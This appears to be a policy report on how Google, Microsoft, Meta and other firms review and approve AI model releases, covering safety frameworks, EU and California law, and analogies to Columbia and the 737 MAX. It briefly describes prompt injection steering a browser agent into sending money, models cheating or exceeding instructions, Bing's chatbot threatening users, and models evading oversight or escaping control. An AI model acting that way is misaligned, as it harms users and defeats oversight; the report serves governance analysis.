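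The inherent risk assessment then examines what the model could do without safeguards. Google runs "early warning evaluations" of specific dangerous abilities and tries to give the model suitable tools and enough computing power to show what a finished system might achieve. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set of hacking tests but solved none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. It passed 3 of 11 tests of situational awareness and 1 of 4 tests of stealth. Google sets an alert threshold somewhat below each critical level so that it has time to prepare before a later model crosses the critical level.

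Mitigation covers the security of the model's weights and safeguards on its use, such as refusal training, monitoring, identity checks and account suspension. In the residual risk assessment, Google tests these safeguards and estimates how much risk remains. A model that has reached a critical level also needs a safety case, a documented argument that the risk of a particular deployment is acceptably low.

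If a model has reached no threshold, Google considers its risk acceptable under its framework and the process ends. Otherwise Google weighs several factors, including how widely it will release the model and what is already available elsewhere. If a competitor's public model is equally dangerous and less well protected, releasing Google's model may add little risk. That argument is sound for a single release, but if every company used it, each could point to the weakest safeguards among its rivals and none would have to improve.

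The breadth of a release matters more for Google than for most developers. Suppose one user in 10 million makes a determined attempt to get help with a weapon, and the safeguards fail in 1% of attempts. A product with 10 million users would face one attempt, with a 1% chance of failure. Products with a billion users in total would face 100 attempts, with a 63% chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). These figures are invented, but they show how a risk that is acceptable in one product can become unacceptable when the same model goes into ten, even if neither the model nor its safeguards change. Google lists the scope of deployment as a factor but doesn't set a number of users that would reopen the decision.

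*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April update, welcomes the tracked levels but calls the new governance section thin and criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment with limited accountability to outsiders. The framework leaves approval to "the appropriate governance function". Only the progress report names the Launch Review forum as the body that approves models, and neither document specifies which body would approve a risky internal use.

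### When a later version needs a new assessment

Every new frontier model needs a full assessment before its first external deployment, apart from the small private releases already mentioned. The rule for later versions of a model changed in 2026. Under version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as the company applied it to Gemini 3 Pro, an updated model needed a further assessment if it had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. Version 3.1 requires one only if Google also believes that the gain could materially undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk.

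If a new version of a model translates much better but knows no more biology than before, version 3.0 of Google's framework would arguably have required another round of testing, while version 3.1 lets Google skip it. This saves time for more useful tests. But Google must judge whether a gain is dangerous before it has run the full tests designed to find out. It can reduce this problem by running shorter versions of the early warning evaluations, which the framework allows but does not require.

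Google sensibly compares each version with the last one that had a full assessment, rather than with the version just before it. If five updates each raise a score by four percentage points, the fifth counts as a gain of 20 points, so a model can't become much more dangerous through a series of seemingly minor updates.

Both conditions concern capability, so a model version that is no more capable but cheats more often or refuses less would not necessarily meet either. Version 3.1 of Google's framework partly fills this gap by having Google periodically assess the tendencies of models that reach the tracked level for misalignment. Version 3.0 treated misalignment as exploratory and had no explicit rules for accepting the risk.

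### An unchanged model in a browser agent

Suppose Google assesses a model, finds that it reaches no threshold and releases it as a chatbot. A year later, the Chrome team wants to use the same weights to operate a browser, where the model will read pages written by strangers, fill in forms and use the customer's accounts.

The framework does not explicitly require a reassessment after this change. Google checks for material capability changes when a round of post-training ends, but this change involved no training. The rule about "subsequent versions" does not clearly apply either, because there is no new version. Google could still reassess the model at its discretion, since it describes risk management as continuing after deployment and learns from incidents.

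There is a good argument that moving a model into a new product need not trigger new tests. The original tests are supposed to include the tools and extra computing power that later systems will probably have. If Google tested the model as a capable agent before releasing it as a chatbot, testing it again in Chrome would not reveal much more about its maximum ability.

But testers have to guess what those later tools will be, and tools can make a large difference. If a model completes each step of a 50-step task with 99% reliability, it finishes the task 61% of the time. With a tool that catches and corrects half its mistakes, it finishes 78% of the time with no change to its weights. A browser agent also faces dangers that have little to do with its maximum ability. A chatbot misled by a malicious web page may give a wrong answer, but a browser agent may send somebody's money to the page's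 owner.

If the model has already reached a threshold, however, Google must approve the remaining risk before an external deployment, taking into account the scope of the "proposed" deployment. On a natural reading, putting the model into Chrome is a new deployment and needs approval. But Google defines external deployments as "model releases", and it had already released this model, so the rule could also be read as not requiring another approval. Google could remove the doubt by stating explicitly that new tools or a much larger audience reopen the assessment.

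A safety case would make the problem easier to notice. For example, the case for the chatbot might rest on four claims: the model usually refuses dangerous requests, jailbreaks take experts many hours, monitoring catches most people who persist, and the model can only produce text. Moving the model into a browser makes the last claim false and may weaken the second, since attackers could also reach the model through web pages. Anyone who checked the old case against the new product would see which parts needed new evidence. Google DeepMind (2025) extended safety case reviews from external launches to large internal deployments once a model reaches certain critical levels. But the chatbot in this example has reached none of those levels, so Google would not have had to write a safety case for it.

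That leaves the product review, and Chrome's safeguards suggest that Google's product teams take the difference seriously. A separate model called the User Alignment Critic can block actions that don't match the user's request. Rules limit the agent to websites relevant to the task, and a classifier checks each page for prompt injection. The user must confirm purchases, social media posts and the use of passwords. Google also built automated systems that test the agent by trying to mislead it.

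These safeguards address the most obvious new risks, and model reviewers could not have designed them without knowing how the browser worked. But product reviewers still have to catch anything the earlier assessment missed about the model as an agent. The critic may also make the same mistakes as the agent if Google trained the two alike.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model and within days opened it to free users of the Gemini app. It had not published a model card, the document in which developers describe a model's limits and safety results. Critics accused the company of breaking public promises (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*).

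Google made these promises in three agreements. At the White House in July 2023, it pledged to publish reports, including safety test results, on major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. In October 2023, it accepted a G7 code of conduct that called for public reporting on what advanced systems can do and where their use is inappropriate. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it promised to be open about how it assessed risk and whether governments or other outsiders took part.

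Google told *Fortune* on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that the documents were "forthcoming", but it had still published nothing a week later. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that there was no model card because the release was experimental, and that Google would publish one when the model became generally available. Google published a short card in mid-April, about three weeks after release.

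Critics were concerned about the speed of releases as well as the paperwork. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told *Fortune* that nobody would bring a car or a plane to market and look into its safety later. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, thought companies unable to keep such basic promises were releasing models too quickly. Google did not answer when *Fortune* asked whether British or American government testers had examined the model. In August 2025, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google denied the accusation.

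There is no evidence, including the missing model card, that Google skipped its internal tests. But the critics had the stronger case about publication. The White House pledge covered public releases, and it is hard to argue that a model available free to anyone with a Google account wasn't one. Google's best defence is that the passages at issue set no deadline. But a report published weeks after release can't help people decide whether to use the model in those weeks, and outsiders can't point out a missing test before the public is exposed to the risk.

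Google's policy caused part of the delay. In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised one detailed technical report per model family, after the 2.5 series became generally available. The series reached general availability in June, about 12 weeks after the public first got the model. Under this policy, a developer could postpone the detailed report for as long as it kept a popular model in preview.

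Under the current framework, whether a model needs an assessment depends on whether people outside Google can use it, not on whether it is called "experimental" or a "preview". Only a small private release can qualify for the exception. The framework governs when Google assesses a model but not when it publishes the results, so a repeat of the 2025 dispute would not necessarily break it.

### Gemini 3 and Gemini 4

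Google published its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro at launch, unlike the first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out after people had begun deciding whether to use that model. The Gemini 3 Pro report explained why Google considered the model safe to deploy and summarised tests by outside groups.

Gemini 4 Argon had a staged release. Google withheld it from the public when Kavukcuoglu announced it on 30 September 2026, according to *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (AFP, 2026). *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) reports that trusted cyber defenders received a version without the model's usual guardrails against hacking. Everyone else got access on 13 October. Google published an account of its safety work the same day, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), and its full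 safety report is dated October 2026.

The first stage is a hard case for Google's definition of a low-risk external deployment, which is based on small scale and privacy, not on the strength of the safeguards. Giving an unguarded model to a few dozen trusted security firms might meet that definition, although a stolen password at any of them could give an attacker a powerful hacking tool. Google's reviewers would have to accept that risk before skipping the full assessment. The framework allows them to skip it, but nothing public indicates that they did so for Argon.

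Google's Argon report is much broader than a model card. It covers outside testing, resistance to jailbreaks, and whether the model cheats or exceeds its instructions. Its long section on loss of control reports no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, a finding directly relevant to the critical level for accelerating research. The section also reports that parts of the work are becoming automated, while people remain involved.

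*Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced Carbon on 28 October, 15 days after Argon's general release, as Google's strongest model, with state-of-the-art cybersecurity abilities. If Carbon came from a separate foundational training run, it was a new frontier model and needed its own full assessment. If it came from Argon's run, it needed one only if its gains could undermine the reasons for accepting Argon's risks. A marked improvement in hacking ability clearly could, so Carbon seems to call for a full assessment either way. Gemini 4 Hydrogen is a less clear case, although far more people use it.

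### How EU law treats a company's own products

Until recently these reviews were almost entirely voluntary. The EU's AI Act now imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. It distinguishes a model from an AI system, which adds parts such as a user interface, so a company might argue that it never put its model on the market, only a search engine that contains it.

Under Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, if a provider builds its own model into its own system and makes the system available, the model counts as placed on the market too. The duties for models then apply in addition to those for systems. Recitals explain a law and do not themselves create duties, but the European Commission took the same view in its July 2025 guidelines, which give a chatbot and a mobile app as examples. The rules for models would therefore apply to Gemini even if Google offered it only through Search.

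The EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce "systemic" risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, 3% of 2024 revenue (about $350 billion) would be roughly $10.5 billion.

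Under the 2024 wording of Article 75, the Commission's AI Office can supervise both a model and the system built on it if the same provider develops both. One authority can then trace a problem from Gemini's weights to the Gemini app. When Microsoft builds a product on OpenAI's GPT, the providers differ, so national authorities would normally supervise the product while the AI Office supervised OpenAI's model.

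In November 2025 the Commission proposed changing Article 75 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would make the AI Office the only supervisor of most systems whose provider also made the model, and give it responsibility for AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. Parliament and the member states negotiated over the package in 2026. The 2024 wording may no longer apply, so readers who need the exact current division of powers should check the consolidated Act.

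The Act's main duties are broad, and companies can use the EU's Code of Practice to show they comply. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A signatory has to give the AI Office a report on each of its most powerful models, normally by the time it puts the model on the market. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, drafted a sample safety framework with separate headings for the contents of these reports and for updates to them.

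The Code goes further than Google's framework in the case of the browser agent. A company that has signed the Code must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting a model's risks no longer holds. The Code's examples include access to new tools and a material change in how the model is used or built into other systems, so a company may have to update its report even if it hasn't retrained the model. If a deliberate change to the model prompts the update, the company must finish the new assessment before it releases the change.

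Google's framework uses nearly the same phrase about undermining the justification for accepting a risk, but ties it to a gain in the model's capability. Under the Code, Google would still judge whether the move to Chrome was important enough, but would find it harder to defend not considering the question.

### California and internal use

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time they deploy a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of any outside evaluators.

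A delay like the one over Gemini 2.5 Pro would now be illegal in California if the model was large enough to be covered. The law's definition of deployment includes making a model available to a third party for use, with no exception for public previews. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is a tiny sum for Alphabet, though a public finding that it had broken the law might matter more.

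Under SB 53, a new product built on an existing model requires another report only if the developer releases a "substantially modified" version of the model. The law lets each large developer explain in its framework how it decides which modifications are substantial. Google's framework uses the same term and interprets it in terms of capability.

| Change | Google's framework | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 |
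|---|---|---|---|
| New frontier model for the public | Full assessment before release | Report to the AI Office | Public report by the day of release |
| More capable later version | Full assessment if the gain could undermine the earlier justification | Updated report on a similar test | New public report if the modification is substantial |
| Same weights, new product or tools | No explicit trigger | Updated report if the change undermines the justification | No new public report |

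The laws also differ on models that a company uses only internally. Recital 97 exempts models used for purely internal processes if those processes are not essential to a product or service for other people and do not affect anyone's rights. It adds that the most powerful models should always be subject to the relevant duties, but excludes models used only for research and development before release. These statements are hard to reconcile for an unreleased model that writes code for Google Search, because the code ends up in a public service but Google could describe the model as still under development.

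SB 53 deals with internal use more directly, requiring a large developer's framework to cover catastrophic risks from the use of its models inside the company, including the risk that a model will get around oversight. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of those risks. These summaries are not public and are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

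California's definition of catastrophe has a lower threshold than the one used earlier. A single incident must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. But the definition covers only certain causes: expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from its developer's control. If an accidental bug in AI-written software wiped out a country's medical records, the incident would probably fall outside the definition, however many people died.

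## How large companies divide authority over safety

The EU's Code of Practice asks companies to assign responsibility for their models' most serious risks, but each company chooses who can approve or stop a launch. That choice may be obvious when a company has one product, but in a company with dozens, the people who trained a model and the people who built a product on it often report to different executives. It might be that neither group is responsible for what happens when the model is used in the product.

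### Three arrangements

Suppose Gmail's managers want its assistant to pay bills that arrive by email. Under central approval, a company-wide safety body reviews the feature, and Gmail cannot launch it without that body's consent. Under divisional review, Gmail's own safety staff review it, and Gmail's head decides. Under delegated review, a central body writes the rules, such as one requiring an assistant to ask before making any payment. Gmail's staff check that the feature follows the rules and send only unusual or dangerous cases to the central body.

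| | Central approval | Divisional review | Delegated review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the product | Limited, because reviewers see many products briefly | Best | Good, if local staff understand the rules |
| Independence from sales targets | Strong, if the body has its own budget | Weak | Depends on who pays and promotes local reviewers |
| Speed | Slow when many launches are waiting | Fast | Fast for ordinary launches |
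| Power to stop a launch | Clear | Belongs to the division's head | Clear only for cases that reach the central body |

Safety reviewers' independence from product divisions matters because a division doesn't bear the whole cost of its mistakes. Suppose Gmail would earn $5 million by launching a feature a month early, with a 1% chance of a flaw that would cost Gmail $50 million and the rest of the company $1 billion. Gmail's managers would launch because the division's expected loss is only $0.5 million, even though the company as a whole should wait because its expected loss is $10.5 million. Central reviewers can have the opposite bias, since they get blamed for bad launches and get little credit for good ones, so they may hold up features that would have helped people.

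Divisional teams can also easily miss dangers that arise from the interaction between products, such as the invitation attacks on Gemini. A central body is more likely to notice them, but only if it knows which products the assistant can reach.

### Where the companies fit

Microsoft is the clearest case of delegated review. According to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), a company-wide Responsible AI Standard sets requirements for models, the services customers build on, and finished applications. A council of vice presidents from every part of the business, led by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, holds quarterly oversight meetings. Below the council, division-level leaders and "champions" in the product groups put the Standard into practice.

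An employee who wants to release something answers a few factual questions, and software assigns the project the requirements for its level of risk. From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release, or about ten every working day. A small central group could not study each one in depth, so Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI concentrates on "Sensitive Uses", which could affect a person's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious injury or restrict human rights. It received more than 450 such cases in the same year. These figures do not show how many launches the reviewers stopped or changed.

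Microsoft has additional rules for its most capable models. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), early signs of a high-risk ability trigger a deeper assessment, while less capable models stay under the general programme.

Google uses central approval for models and something closer to delegated review for products. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum must approve each model, while a mixture of central experts and application-focused forums reviews products.

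Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework, one of twelve such policies listed in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, sets company rules for extreme risks such as weapons and cyberattacks. Most problems with a home assistant or a shopping assistant would fall outside the framework, and it is unclear who at Amazon makes the final decision to launch those products.

xAI also has a published framework. But reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, found that it defined no decision-making authority and no body for advice, audit or oversight. They considered its thresholds "effectively non-binding" as a result.

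| Company | Closest arrangement | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Central approval for models, delegated review for products | Who settles a dispute between reviewers and executives |
| Microsoft | Delegated review, with central review of sensitive uses | How often reviewers stop a launch |
| Meta | Delegated review, increasingly automated | Whether product teams recognise new risks |
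| Amazon | Central rules for extreme risks, otherwise unclear | Who approves consumer products |
| xAI | None that is clear | Whether anyone below the top can stop a launch |

### Google brings its lab and its chatbot together

Alphabet used to have two large AI labs. Google Brain belonged to Google's research division, while DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, kept more distance from the company's products. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. In April 2023 Google merged the labs into Google DeepMind under Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders. Google moved its Responsible AI research teams into the merged lab a year later, and the Gemini app team in October 2024.

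In 2026, before the release of Gemini 4, Pichai and Hassabis told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would hand over daily management of Google DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu and become the lab's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Kavukcuoglu would report to Pichai, and his responsibilities include frontier research, Gemini development and the Gemini app.

This arrangement has an advantage for safety, because users' reports of flaws in the Gemini app can reach the people who train the next model without crossing between divisions. But one executive is now responsible both for a model's safety and for the growth of an app that depends on it. In his message, Pichai listed the app's more than 950 million monthly users among Google's successes and wrote, "We have to continue to move fast and with clear purpose here."

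Neither man said who would approve model releases after the change. The Launch Review forum is part of Google DeepMind, so its members may work for the executive whose models they judge, unless Google has them report to someone else.

Google has other bodies that advise on safety. Google DeepMind (2025) described an AGI Safety Council, led by the lab's co-founder Shane Legg, that recommends safety measures for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The council worked with the Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal review group whose co-chairs included the lab's chief operating officer.

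The AGI Futures Council has more senior members, drawn from Google's top management and Alphabet's board. According to Google, it gives both groups recommendations on long-term opportunities and risks, including technical safety and security. Directors could use it to learn of a danger before they received a finished business plan, and they have the power to replace the chief executive. But the council does not approve launches, and some of its members manage the business it advises on. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, are directors who together hold just over half of the shareholder votes, which limits how far the other directors could oppose them.

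### Who can stop a Gemini release?

Google's Frontier Safety Framework devotes three sentences to governance. They state that the company has a comprehensive internal structure, clearly allocated responsibility for risks, and legal, compliance and safety reviews with "escalation procedures".

The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a member of the research organisation GovAI writing in a personal capacity, criticises this section for leaving out the decisions that matter most. It objects that Google doesn't say who makes particular decisions or can block a launch, how staff escalate concerns, or how the company settles disputes between teams.

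Suppose the Launch Review forum rejects a model two days before Search is due to adopt it, and the head of Search thinks the forum has exaggerated the danger. The dispute would presumably go to Kavukcuoglu and then to Pichai, who are both responsible for the model's commercial success as well as its safety. The forum would have much more power if it could delay the launch until the directors had heard both sides, even if the directors usually agreed with Pichai.

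In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute also found it unclear which body inside Google could halt a deployment independently of the executives. It recommended an executive risk officer and an independent audit. Anthropic, by comparison, has a Responsible Scaling Officer and has committed to third-party checks on whether it follows its own procedures.

Google may well have detailed internal rules that it hasn't published, so the short public section is weak evidence that its employees don't know who decides. But outsiders can't tell whether Google follows rules they haven't seen, and an employee who thinks a manager has overstepped has no public commitment to cite.

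Publishing the rule would not be enough on its own, because safety staff could know the limits of their authority and still be unable to stop a launch. OpenAI's framework, for example, states that the company's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and the institute recommended removing that power.

### Microsoft's test in India

Microsoft depends heavily on models it did not train, so it also had to agree with OpenAI on who would review them. According to Microsoft, the two companies set up the processes of a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. They also agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in a later product.

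In June 2024 the *New York Times* reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India in 2022 without waiting for the board's approval. The test ran on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, before OpenAI had released the model. In April 2026 the *New Yorker* published a longer investigation based on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. According to a summary by the Indian news outlet Madhyamam, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, the magazine reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that users did not know they were part of it.

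Microsoft at first denied the claim, telling the *Times* that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. It later acknowledged that small tests in India had mixed Bing's results with results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand. It said the board approved them afterwards.

The board was supposed to decide whether the model was ready for any users, and approval after this test could not protect the people who had already used it. There is no evidence that the test seriously harmed anyone. Companies routinely try new features on a small share of users, and a small test is a sensible first stage of a rollout.

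The companies may also have missed a warning. Some early testers of Bing's chatbot complained about its behavior months before its public launch in February 2023, after which it insulted and threatened several users. Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot Sydney* criticized Microsoft for not disclosing at first that it had tested the chatbot in India, or what it might have learned there. It is unclear whether the testers who complained had received answers from GPT-4. If they had, a proper review of the test would have given both companies a reason to look at those complaints before millions of people could use the chatbot.

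The board and the rule requiring its approval already existed in 2022, but the product team could still give users access to the model without the board's consent. A company can enforce such a rule with software as well as policy, by configuring its servers not to run a model for the public until the reviewers have recorded their approval. Engineers would still need a way to override this block in emergencies, but the system would log each override.

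Microsoft has expanded its review programme a great deal since then. It rewrote its Standard in the year to mid-2026 and added a chapter on using other companies' AI applications. It also updated its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI, which may make it easier for an employee to report a skipped review. It is not publicly known whether a product team could still skip a review.

### Meta automates its risk reviews

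At Microsoft, a product team reportedly bypassed the reviewers. Meta changed its process so that most launches would no longer need human reviewers. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), a report for the American broadcaster NPR, described internal documents about a plan to automate up to 90% of the company's product risk assessments. These assessments covered privacy, harm to minors and the spread of false or violent content on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

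Previously, human assessors had to approve an update before it could go to billions of users. Under the new process, a product team completes a questionnaire and in most cases gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. Before launch, the team confirms that it has met these requirements. People still review some projects, for example those with new kinds of risk, but the product team decides whether to ask for a human review.

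Zvika Krieger, who was Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and have little incentive to put privacy first. He said some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, thought a company that wanted both speed and quality would need more AI, because people can only do so much in a given time. She also thought people should check the AI systems.

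Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people still handled "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions. According to the documents NPR saw, Meta was also considering automating reviews of AI safety and risks to young people. These accounts are compatible, because some projects in those areas are probably harmless, such as a new button colour in an app for teenagers. But sorting projects by risk is difficult, because a team that doesn't recognise a new risk won't report it on the questionnaire or ask for a human reviewer.

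An audit may not catch such mistakes in time. Suppose Meta automates 900 assessments in a month and the system wrongly clears 18 of them. If auditors check a random 5%, they will review 45 decisions and find about one of the 18 on average, with about a 40% chance of finding none. Over a year, the audit would give a fair estimate of the error rate, but nearly all of the flawed features would have reached users first. Auditors would do better to focus on features that involve children, location data or new permissions, even if the system rated them as safe.

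Meta has published encouraging results for a related task, reviewing changes to its code. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Nagappan, 2026) reports that a system called RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and put more than 331,000 of them into use. Changes that RADAR reviewed caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and engineers had to undo them a third as often.

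The comparison is weak evidence of how well RADAR reviews code, because the system is meant for low-risk changes. If simple changes caused an incident once in 10,000 cases and difficult ones once in 200, giving RADAR all the simple changes and people all the difficult ones would make RADAR's incident rate one-fiftieth of theirs, even if both reviewed equally well. The low rate suggests that Meta can identify safe changes to code. But a faulty change often crashes something or triggers an alarm soon afterwards, whereas a feature that makes teenagers anxious may take years to show its effects.

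Meta went further with automation after the NPR report, laying off staff in the organisation that reviewed products for risk in October 2025, according to the *New York Times*. *Does Meta Care About User Safety*, from the American privacy group EPIC, argued that AI can't accurately assess risks that depend on how people and technology interact. It also criticised Meta for allowing its chatbots to have sexual conversations with minors until news outlets reported on them. But human reviewers can also approve harmful rules. *Reuters* reported in August 2025 that Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved chatbot rules that permitted romantic conversations with children.

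A similar argument has since arisen over content moderation, in which Meta judges users' posts rather than its own products. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, summarises complaints that employees made to the *Guardian* in November. They called the move to AI a "mess" and said the AI struggled with nuance, particularly in languages other than English. Meta answered that its newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more real violations. These claims don't necessarily conflict either, because an average can improve while results in a smaller language get worse.

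Products may get more human review in the European Union, because Meta's European headquarters in Ireland still makes the decisions about products and data there. If reviewers in Ireland regularly find problems that the automated system missed, Meta will have good evidence about which risks should go back to human reviewers elsewhere.

### The Columbia accident

Accident investigators in other industries have often examined whether a company or agency gave its safety staff enough authority. On 1 February 2003, the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven people on board. A piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them.

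The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's organisation and culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam strike did. The managers responsible for the shuttle's schedule and budget also controlled its technical requirements, including exceptions to them. The board recommended an independent technical authority that would control the requirements and be the only body able to waive them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

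By the shuttle board's standard, the people who set the conditions for releasing Gemini should not also run the Gemini app, and an executive who wanted an exception should have to ask someone with no stake in the launch date. The comparison has limits, because the shuttle flew only a few times a year, while Microsoft reviews about ten AI products and features a day. An independent authority of the kind the board wanted could examine every new frontier model, but not every feature. The board also drew its evidence mainly from one programme after a disaster, when it is easy to overestimate how clear the warnings had been.

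### Boeing and delegated certification

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave false readings. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft but had delegated much of the detailed work to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf.

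A committee of the US House of Representatives found in 2020 that the FAA had delegated too much and that the arrangement created conflicts of interest. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of the authorised employees who responded reported undue pressure. Boeing assumed in an early safety assessment that MCAS could move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. It later raised that limit to 2.5 degrees during development, and some of the FAA officials responsible did not know this.

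Delegated review at an AI company has similar weak points. A reviewer may hesitate to delay a product if their promotion depends on the head of that product. The central office also can't reconsider a change it hasn't been told about, such as a chatbot gaining permission to make payments after its review. Microsoft and Meta could reduce the pressure on local reviewers by having the central office, rather than the product group, decide their pay and promotion.

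Unlike a company's own safety office, the FAA was an outside regulator with legal power to ground an aircraft. An internal office usually has less protection from executives, so the problem could be worse in an AI company. But the FAA had delegated work to manufacturers for decades while flying became much safer, so the crashes are evidence only against delegation without independence and full information.

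### Car parts that many models share

Car recalls show what can happen when many products use the same part. The Japanese company Takata supplied airbag inflators to 19 carmakers selling in the United States. Some exploded and threw metal fragments at drivers and passengers, and the resulting recalls covered about 67 million inflators in that country alone. Replacing them took years, partly because manufacturers could not make enough new ones.

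In 2014 General Motors recalled 2.6 million cars because the ignition switch could slip out of position and turn off the engine and airbags. Its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. An investigation for the company, led by the lawyer Anton Valukas, found that the problem had passed through many committees over more than a decade without anyone taking responsibility for it. An engineer had approved an improved switch without changing the part number, which made it much harder for investigators to see why newer cars did not have the problem. AI companies could create the same confusion by changing the model behind a product without changing the name.

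As with outages, sharing parts need not change the expected number of failures, so large recalls do not prove that sharing makes cars less safe overall. Suppose ten car models sell 300,000 cars each, and any design of a part has a 2% chance of a serious defect. The company would recall 60,000 cars on average whether or not the models share the part, but if they do, there is a 2% chance that it must recall all 3 million. The number of replacement parts and the speed at which the factory can make them then matter far more.

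Sharing a part between products can also change the chance of a defect. Kamalini Ramdas and Taylor Randall studied car brakes in *Does Component Sharing Help or Hurt Reliability?* (2008) and found that sharing improves reliability because manufacturers learn from making more of the same part, but can also reduce it because a part designed for one particular car tends to suit that car better. They measured how long parts lasted, not the size of recalls, so their study can't show whether sharing makes the total harm larger.

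The comparison with software also fails at the repair stage. Google can copy a corrected model to all its data centres without building a factory, but finding a correction that works in every product is the bottleneck. The brake study is a useful warning here, because a correction that works in Search may not work in a robot.

### The case that large companies govern AI better

A large technology company already has many things that a new lab has to build. It has dealt with stolen passwords, data leaks, abusive users and legal complaints for years, and it can spread the cost of specialists over many products. Google reports that its Content Adversarial Red Team, which tries to make products misbehave, completed more than 350 exercises in 2025. In the same year, Microsoft's AI Red Team carried out more than 100 operations, and its security response centre received over 11,000 submissions.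 Microsoft also wrote incident plans for 13 subjects so that staff would not have to assign roles during an emergency.

Companies can also build a protection into the systems that all their products use. *PrivacyLib* (Nagabhairava, Roth and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta software library that applies privacy controls when programs access data. If a rule forbids using certain data for advertising, engineers do not have to rely on every team remembering it. Few small labs have enough products or data to justify this kind of work.

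A diversified company may also be under less pressure to release models. Google can delay a model and still earn money from Search, whereas a lab that sells only AI may need the release to pay its bills. This argument is weaker now that Google has put Gemini into Search, because a delay may affect its main business too.

If these advantages were decisive, labs inside large companies should get better ratings. The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies on evidence up to June 2026. The overall scores run from 0 to 4.3. The "current harms" category includes privacy, safety benchmarks and incident response, and "governance" includes company structure and whistleblower protection.

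| Company | Type | Overall | Current harms | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI company | 2.66 | B− | B |
| OpenAI | AI company | 2.28 | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | Part of a larger business | 2.01 | C | C− |
| Meta | Part of a larger business | 1.32 | D− | D+ |
| Z.ai | AI company | 0.88 | C− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Part of a larger business | 0.87 | C− | D− |
| xAI | Part of a larger business | 0.65 | F | F |
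| DeepSeek | AI company | 0.47 | D− | F |
| Mistral | AI company | 0.33 | F | F |

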